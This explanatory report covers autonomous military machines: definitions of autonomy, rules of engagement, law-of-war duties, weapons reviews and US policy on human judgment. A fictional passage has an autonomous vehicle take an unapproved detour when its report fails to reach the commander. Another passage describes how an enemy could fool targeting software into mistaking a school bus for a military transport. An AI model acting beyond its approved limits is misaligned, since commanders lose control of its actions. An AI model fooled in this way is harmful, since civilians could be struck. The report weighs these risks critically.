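# Autonomous teammates in the military: rules of engagement, trust and human responsibility

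## What an autonomous teammate is and whom it answers to

An autonomous teammate is a machine, armed or unarmed, that has a role in a military unit and some freedom in how it carries out that role. Armed forces have long used machines that people steer or aim. They are now adding machines that make some decisions themselves while carrying out missions with crewed aircraft and ground units, which military writers call human-machine teaming.

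In a trial at the Woomera range in South Australia, announced on 9 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. It worked with two crewed aircraft, an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a large radar and a team of controllers, and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter. The three took off from separate places before joining the exercise. Meier's *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Conducts First Autonomous Air-to-Air Missile Shot* reports that an operator aboard the Wedgetail controlled the Ghost Bat and held "engagement authority", the power to permit or refuse a shot. The Super Hornet supplied targeting data, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). Boeing (2025) said no autonomous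 aircraft had completed an engagement with an AIM-120 before.

The Australian Department of Defence's announcement, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), described the aircraft as a "loyal wingman" to the other two. The phrase is standard in the field, and it raises the question of what a machine must be to count as a "teammate".

### Teammate or tool

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from two think tanks in London and Washington, distinguishes a teammate from a tool by the feedback between operator and machine. An artillery crew knows what its gun can do and can predict the result, barring faults and miscalculation. The gun produces no information or behaviour of its own for the crew to take into account. With a drone in contested airspace, the operator's limits shape what the drone does, and the drone's output, such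 as its own classification of a target, changes what the operator does next. The guide does not count full autonomy, in which people do nothing after designing and starting the system, as teaming, because the two sides no longer depend on each other.

An autonomous teammate can be software without a body. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, divide a team into humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces between them. They require only that the machine have "a degree of agency" to make determinations in support of a mission, so software that searches images for objects of interest qualifies.

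The reasons for calling a machine a "teammate" are largely practical. People tend to do better where context matters, and machines where the work requires speed, precision or very large volumes of data, so a unit gains by planning for them to work together. The word also changes training, because soldiers must learn when to check the machine's output and the limits of what it can do, as well as how to operate it. Nurkin and Siegel therefore want as much attention paid to the human operators' skills and trust as to the machines.

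The objection to the word "teammate" is that it credits a machine with loyalty and duty, which it does not have. Much of the support for this objection comes from writers who favour teaming. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accept that the mutual trust military doctrine expects between commanders and subordinates does not extend to machines. A commander can gain confidence in a machine from its record, but the machine cannot return it because it has no shared experience or belief. They also imagine a supply vehicle that keeps close to the platoon sergeant unless someone orders it elsewhere. Soldiers might conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant, like a military working dog, when in fact it stays close because a quirk in its reward function (the score its software learned to maximise) gives extra weight to familiar data. The example is harmless,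 but a soldier who believes in the bond will predict the vehicle's behaviour wrongly as soon as the data change.

"Teammate" therefore fairly describes how the work is shared but is a poor guide to the machine's character. Soldiers may sense this. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans.

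### Degrees of autonomy

For armed machines, the most widely cited definitions are American. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first US policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known as Directive 3000.09. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Its categories turn on who selects the target:

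- An *autonomous weapon system*, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a subtype. It too selects its own targets, but operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still track targets, rank them, time the shot and home in by itself.

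A "specific target group" is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. A drone sent to destroy the column now crossing a certain bridge can therefore be semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a less clear case, in which a drone swarm is launched at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

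Academic writers more often speak of a decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot strike until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it strikes unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The first two correspond only roughly to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous because someone chose its target beforehand, although nobody approves the final attack.

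Owners may also let a machine do less than it can. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, so Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is in practice run as a semi-autonomous one. If a person both chose the target and held authority over the shot at Woomera, the Ghost Bat acted as a semi-autonomous weapon system by the US definition, even though Boeing called the event an autonomous engagement.

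Many autonomous teammates fall outside these categories because the directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. For the weapons it does cover, the standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### Command, control and intent

Military doctrine separates command from control. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and their job is to decide and lead. Control is a narrower authority that covers part of a subordinate organisation's activities and concerns the execution of orders. In a mission like the one at Woomera, the officer who orders the mission and sets its limits holds command, and the operator in the Wedgetail exercises control.

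Most Western forces say they practice a style of leadership called mission command, which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states what the operation must achieve, why, and how much risk is acceptable, and leaves subordinates to work out how. The main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Subordinates fall back on it when their orders no longer fit the situation or the radio fails. Doctrine calls independent action within the bounds of the intent "disciplined initiative".

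Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional story to show how this might work with a machine. An infantry commander has an unconscious casualty who needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes with estimates of time, exposure and mechanical risk. The commander picks the middle one and gives the vehicle a spoken order to put concealment ahead of speed, report at once if exposure rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

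On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour based on the intent to save the life, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

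Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it would among people. The story supports that view less than it might, because they also wrote its ending, in which the casualty stays stable and the commander agrees. Their comparison of doctrines is more cautious, rating commander's intent, orders and initiative as applicable to machines in some contexts but not others. A sergeant who exceeds an order draws on years of shared training and can face discipline for a bad call. The vehicle has only the priorities its designers managed to encode, and if those are wrong, the same freedom could lead it to take the casualty somewhere worse.

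Under US policy, an autonomous teammate answers to a human chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, defines that chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. A machine can carry out orders from the chain but cannot be part of it. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, so that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Under the ethical principles in the 2023 directive, the department's personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

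### Rules of engagement

A commander's intent sets out what a subordinate should achieve, and rules of engagement limit the force available for achieving it. The rules are orders from a competent authority that specify when, where, against whom and how force may be used. A rule might forbid pilots to fire across a border, require them to identify an aircraft by two independent means before shooting, or require a general's approval for using a certain weapon. A pilot needs to know these rules before take-off, and an armed uncrewed wingman has to operate within them too.

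Governments and senior commanders issue rules of engagement. In the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues standing rules on the authority of the Secretary of Defense, and commanders add measures for particular operations. In a NATO operation, the alliance's governing council approves the rules, and member states may hold their own forces to stricter ones. In general, a subordinate commander may narrow the permissions received from above but not widen them.

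The law of war rests on treaties and custom, and no commander can waive it. Rules of engagement must stay within that law but are often much narrower, for reasons of policy or tactics, and a headquarters can rewrite them overnight. An enemy radar just over a border may be a lawful target but off limits under the rules, so a machine that attacked it could comply with the law and still break its orders. The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires anyone who authorises or operates them to follow the law of war and, as a separate item, the applicable rules of engagement. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" also treats the law, the rules and the commander's intent as separate standards for judging collateral damage.

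### What is in service or on trial in 2026

Uncrewed combat aircraft are the most visible case. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft and placed the first production contracts in June 2026 with General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In September it named the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury (Stassis 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). It now plans to have at least 500 such aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A test version of the FQ-42 has since launched an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay (Singsit, 2 December 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Australia is spending about A$1.4 billion to turn the Ghost Bat into an operational aircraft.

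Smaller armed drones may already be more autonomous. Russia fielded the V2U attack drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator.

Ground robots are less independent. Ukrainian units use them, mostly by remote control, to bring up supplies and evacuate the wounded. Hepworth and colleagues note that remote control is still the main way armed forces use uncrewed systems in general. They also describe an evacuation vehicle that takes spoken orders and chooses its own detours, but this is still a projection.

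Militaries have used targeting software for years. The best-known US example is Project Maven, which detects, tags and traces objects or people of interest in imagery and other intelligence so that analysts can decide where to look first. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. By 2023 the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting was testing them as planning aids in war games, and the June 2026 memorandum calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available" to national security staff without delay. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents act as teammates who propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds no clear place for such agents in the Pentagon's categories, which describe weapons, even though an agent's advice may influence which target a person selects. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the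 AI company Anthropic clashed over how the company's model Claude may be used, including in fully autonomous weapons.

The United States also plans a new headquarters for this kind of force. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported. Each of the services will set up a component command of its own, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A transition team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the ground. Its leaders fixed the timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous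 Warfare Command*, obtained:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces at scale with industry's help. The mission statement does not cover how people will supervise those forces. A new unified combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo.

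## Checking a machine teammate against the law of war

Before an armed machine joins a unit, the state that fields it has to find out whether its forces can use it lawfully. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*), a 1977 treaty with more than 170 states as parties. The United States is not a party. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps to develop it, counts the treaty's main duties in attack (distinction, proportionality and precautions) as customary law, which also binds states that never joined.

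### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians apart from combatants at all times, and civilian objects apart from military objectives. They may direct their operations only at military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship has no military use.

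A machine can help recognize targets by comparing what its sensors detect, such as shape, heat or a radar signal, with a stored description called a target profile. This works best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because their legal status rarely changes. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and course of a type of enemy submarine. Such a weapon is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

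People have to judge the facts that determine whether a person or object is protected from attack, and these may not be visible. A requisitioned civilian vehicle is a target only while it serves the enemy. A civilian stealing weapons from a base would look the same on camera whatever the motive, but one who plans to sell them keeps their protection, while one who is helping the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts.

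Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon system against troop carriers launches an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger the system, or if the commander doesn't know what else might trigger it.

### Proportionality

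Even when the target is lawful, Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker makes this comparison before the attack, so the test is what they could reasonably expect at that time.

Software can help estimate the harm by predicting the blast from a given munition, counting the people near a target and comparing approach angles. The estimate must also cover foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging a city's critical infrastructure. The military advantage is harder to compute because it depends on the commander's plan and on how the battle is going. A bridge may be valuable on the morning of an advance and almost worthless a day later. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so a person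 has to decide what harm is excessive.

Autonomy makes proportionality harder to judge. The user of an autonomous weapon system does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, so they cannot weigh one particular strike. The ICRC concludes that the user must ensure every possible strike would be proportionate, across the whole area and period of use. If a force launches loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, at several radars to defeat one air-defence system, the ICRC allows it to consider what each strike adds to that wider attack. Unrelated strikes must each be judged separately.

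### Precautions

Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning to civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

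A machine may be able to take precautions such as watching a building for hours, getting close enough to use a smaller warhead and breaking off an attack at the last second. People still have to judge whether more care is feasible. According to the ICRC, a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower, human-controlled weapon would let someone stop the attack or warn civilians, the law may require the commander to use it.

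The duty to take precautions also continues after launch. A speaker at a Sanremo round table said that precautions last up to the attack and sometimes through it (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL, 2021). The duty falls on those with the authority and practical ability to act. If an armed wingman loses its radio link, there may be nobody who can still act, so its users must have arranged for that before take-off.

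### People who surrender or are wounded

Combatants are lawful targets until they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of the Protocol protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone an attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, so a commander arguably cannot avoid it by sending a machine whose sensors are too crude to detect this. Article 42 protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress, and Article 40 prohibits denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

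Surrender is hard to put into a target profile because there is no single agreed signal. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC says that a soldier laying down a rifle to raise their hands may look much the same in sensor data as one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards enemy lines for help. Their status can change within seconds, long after the user activated the weapon.

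The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. It warns that swarms unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors and so amount to a denial of quarter, a concern it repeated in an August working paper (ICRC, 2026). It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature. It also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but not all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). Governments have been discussing possible rules at the UN, where an expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

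The case for caution is much stronger for a machine that targets infantry than for one that shoots at drones. Restricting machines to military objects would reduce the problem of surrender but not remove it, because the crews of tanks and ships can also surrender.

### Whether the machine itself must comply

All these duties bind states and people. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful. People often infer that the machine itself need not "comply" with the law, provided its users can comply when they use it.

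An officer can lawfully fire a torpedo even though the torpedo cannot assess proportionality. The same is true of most autonomous weapons in use today. They typically attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a person can nearly always intervene. Little is likely to change before the weapon fires, so the user can make the legal judgments in advance.

An armed robot patrolling a town for six hours is a harder case. In the ICRC's reading, an attack begins when a person activates the machine, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that any strike it might make will be lawful. In a town, that is possible only if the robot can be relied on to hold fire when a law-abiding soldier would. The duty still belongs to the user, but the more freedom a commander gives the machine, the less it matters in practice that the law binds the user and not the machine. That is why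 the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes.

The ICRC acknowledges other views on when such an attack begins. Some legal scholars also argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. The article's wording counts against them on who owes the duty, since only people or states can owe one. Their case is stronger on method, because a commander who must do "everything feasible" to verify a target can use any tool that works, given good evidence that it is reliable in the conditions at hand. Much of that evidence should come from a weapons review.

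### How a weapons review works

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break any international law that binds that state. During the drafting, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but few supported it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state is therefore responsible for reviewing its own weapons, but many probably don't. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so.

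The United States has carried out legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes these reviews from two related American processes. In one, under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, senior officials check whether certain autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons meet the department's policy. The other, test and evaluation, establishes what a weapon can do.

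The reviewer first decides whether the item needs a legal review. Review is required for a sensor or program that is an integral part of a weapon, and for any "means of warfare", which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. This definition excludes navigation software but covers software that helps people choose targets. Buchan's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets for human analysts to check. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a software teammate that recommends targets might not get a legal review there.

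The reviewer next assesses the weapon's intended use, meaning its normal or expected use rather than every conceivable misuse. For an autonomous teammate, this means establishing what it will attack, on what terrain, in what weather and under whose supervision. A machine that is lawful to use against warships in open water may be unlawful to use in a harbour full of ferries.

The reviewer then considers the foreseeable effects. American reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. The ICRC considers a machine indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its effects. It thinks this is likely for some complex swarms and for weapons that keep learning after activation. Article 36 also covers other law that applies to the state, such as human rights law, so a surveillance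 system may raise privacy questions.

Test evidence has to support the legal reviewer's conclusions. If an AI system separates soldiers from civilians very well in trials but nobody can explain how, Buchan warns that its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Its training data may not represent the place where it will fight. An enemy may also deceive it, for instance by altering the look of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

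Reviewers often approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it performed well, and can have those limits written into its rules of engagement. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes, Buchan would have the review require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack and prompt commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present. Such conditions give commanders practical guidance only if they reach the people who use the weapon.

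In Buchan's account, the review starts with a light check when a state begins to study a weapon and goes deeper during development. A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's. Khotcholava (2026) points out in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before deployment, so an early start is useful. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how rigorous they are.

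### When the software changes

A legal review approves a particular version of a machine, but software can change within days. Participants at a US symposium in May 2025 considered an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The obvious fix is to update the software, perhaps within hours. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough ask when such an update needs a new review. Under Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a single headquarters division has to issue another.

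The weapon still targets tanks after the tyre update, but the update could introduce new errors, such as mistaking a lorry loaded with tyres for a tank. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to data or training can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. Testing an update can also take longer than building the next one. If the review begins only when the weapon is ready to deploy and reveals a fault, developers may have to rework every version they have since built on the faulty one.

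Views differ on how often to repeat the review. The ICRC calls for a new one whenever a change affects how the machine selects or engages targets, including a change the machine learned by itself. Buchan requires one after a material change, or when the state's legal obligations change, and rejects continuous review. Turning software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks the enemy's would be a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when a learning system needs another review.

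For retrained targeting software, the ICRC's test seems the safer one, because a developer may not know whether a change is material until someone has tested it. Its cost is delay, which the recent proposals try to reduce. Wood and Hamilton suggested in September 2026 that the United States and other NATO members place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. The advisers would give their views when a company wanted them, and review would run alongside development as a continuous process. McKee and Colclough had earlier offered the Army three options:

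- Lawyers in combat units could make the preliminary review and pass it up for final approval as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could review the basic system and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications.
- A streamlined board could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort them.

Advisers inside companies could catch a bad design while it is still cheap to change. But companies would be free to ignore them, and lawyers who helped design a weapon might find it hard to reject. Someone with no part in the design should make the final decision. Review in the field is quicker, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers there will have the technical help that complex AI requires. Headquarters could help by specifying in advance which changes they may approve and which tests the new version must pass.

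### Could machines observe the law better than soldiers?

The argument for machines starts from how people behave in combat. Soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes angry, and those who wait too long to shoot may die. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how drone pilots far from the battlefield still suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes. Machines do not suffer this strain. A robot at a checkpoint also has no life to protect, so its commander can order it to let a suspicious car come closer and accept losing the robot if the car explodes.

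On this view, a machine should be compared with real soldiers, who make many mistakes. If trials showed that a machine harmed fewer civilians than a patrol doing the same job, the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means might require a commander to send the machine. The ICRC uses the same duty to argue that commanders must sometimes choose a human-controlled weapon. Which choice the duty requires depends on evidence about the particular task.

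The best reply is that machines can be calm and accurate, but the law requires something else. The ICRC describes the classification of targets as "context-specific and values-based", and says it is difficult to reduce completely to numbers. Buchan repeats an example of a soldier who hears rustling in a dense wood and fires blindly into it. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy will attack from that wood. The sound is the same in both cases, but the soldier's knowledge of the situation differs.

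The claim about context is the less secure of the two in this reply, because it rests largely on weapons that match sensor readings to fixed profiles. Newer AI systems can combine images with text, and one with access to the intelligence report might take it into account. The ICRC's paper is a legal argument and does not test whether such a system would do so reliably in combat, against an enemy trying to deceive it.

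The claim about values is harder to answer with better technology. Engineers could train a machine to reproduce experienced commanders' proportionality decisions, and it might do so more consistently than the commanders themselves. But the machine would be applying a view of how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and people would have chosen that view when they selected the training examples. They would remain responsible for that choice even if the machine did the calculation. The case for machines is therefore strongest where people have already settled the legal judgment and the machine only has to recognise a known type of target and hold fire if in doubt.

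## Deciding how much human judgment a use of force needs

Even after a weapon passes its legal review, it can remain unclear how closely a person must be involved in each decision to fire. The law of war places the duties of attack on people, but it does not expressly require a person to approve every strike. The United States addresses this question in a Pentagon directive, and a Senate committee wants to make much of that directive law. Governments have argued about a treaty at the UN for more than ten years.

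### The American rule

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers the whole process of using force, not only the moment of firing, so a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, area, time and kind of target, and then let the machine find individual targets. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters before its release, according to Breaking Defense.

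The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended this at the UN, arguing that no single amount of human judgment suits every situation and that the right amount can differ between weapons, between land, sea and air, and even between functions of the same weapon. That argument is reasonable, but it gives an officer planning a mission very little guidance.

The limits on time and area are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition forty minutes over one valley. If the time runs out while it is following a truck, or the truck leads it into the next valley, it must break off unless an operator tells it to go on. The directive sets no maximum, so even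 a period of forty days could comply if the commander intended it and the weapon's tests supported it.

People can only exercise judgment if they know what the machine is doing. The controls must therefore show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The policy accepts some risk. It requires the services to keep the probability and consequences of failure low, and it defines failure broadly, to include failures caused by jamming, decoys and human error as well as faulty code. In the glossary, "low" means an acceptable level of unintended engagements while the weapon still does its job.

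### Senior review and its exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

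Before development, the officials must confirm that the weapon's design would allow human judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they must confirm that operators and commanders have demonstrated that they can exercise judgment with the actual controls, doctrine and training. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

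An approval covers only the use that the officials examined. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again. For example, a drone approved for attacking radars in open desert would need new approvals before it could hunt vehicles in a town.

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work as autonomous weapons
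- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by engaging equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These exemptions largely follow existing practice. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each interception, and the targets are objects rather than people. An uncrewed wingman could likewise shoot down a missile aimed at it, under supervision, without having gone through senior review, but the exemption would not allow it to search for its own targets.

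The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is less clear-cut because it depends on how the owner intends to use the weapon. A drone's software may be able to select targets even though its owner plans to have a person choose them. Under the directive, a commander who later wants to use that ability must first get specific approval. For many modern drones, then, the difference between an exempt weapon and one that needs the signatures of three senior officials may be a software setting. Exempt weapons must still meet the general standard of human judgment, and they still go through testing and legal review.

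When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review entirely, including the approvals and the checks that go with them. The general standard and the law of war still apply.

Outsiders cannot see how this works in practice. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon. This secrecy matters more than it would under a precise rule, because "appropriate" has no definition. The reviewers' decisions determine what the word means, and the public does not know what the reviewers have accepted.

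### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. It also ordered yearly reviews after that to keep up with changes in AI. The 2023 version replaced one from 2012, so the new timetable is much faster.

The White House gave few instructions about what the updated directive should say. The directive must fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but the memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a drone's strikes and adjusts its settings afterwards arguably has control in that sense, even if nobody judged any of the strikes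 in advance. If the drafters relied on controllability alone, they would weaken the present standard.

They were under pressure from several directions. The memorandum accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, went further and proposed treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting software under rules written mainly for drones and missiles. Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking Defense Secretary Hegseth, among other things, how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops.

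The deadline passed on 3 September, and no report of an updated directive has appeared since. The department could have issued new rules without announcing them, so it is unknown whether it missed the deadline or changed the standard of human judgment. The 2023 directive is still the latest publicly known version, so commanders' published obligations have not changed.

### What the Senate committee proposed

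On 10 June 2026, five days after the president signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense act that would have put the human-judgment standard into law. Only Congress could then have changed the standard, whereas a defense secretary can rewrite a directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

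Under the draft, the standard requires that human operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Much would depend on how these rules are interpreted. If the means of supervision must work throughout a mission, many long-range autonomous weapons would fail the standard. If the design only has to include them, a drone could meet the standard and still continue its mission unsupervised when its communications are jammed.

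The committee would also set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A unit may attribute a near miss to bad luck, and investigators may recognise a fault only after other units have reported the same thing. The records of target selection would help investigators find the cause.

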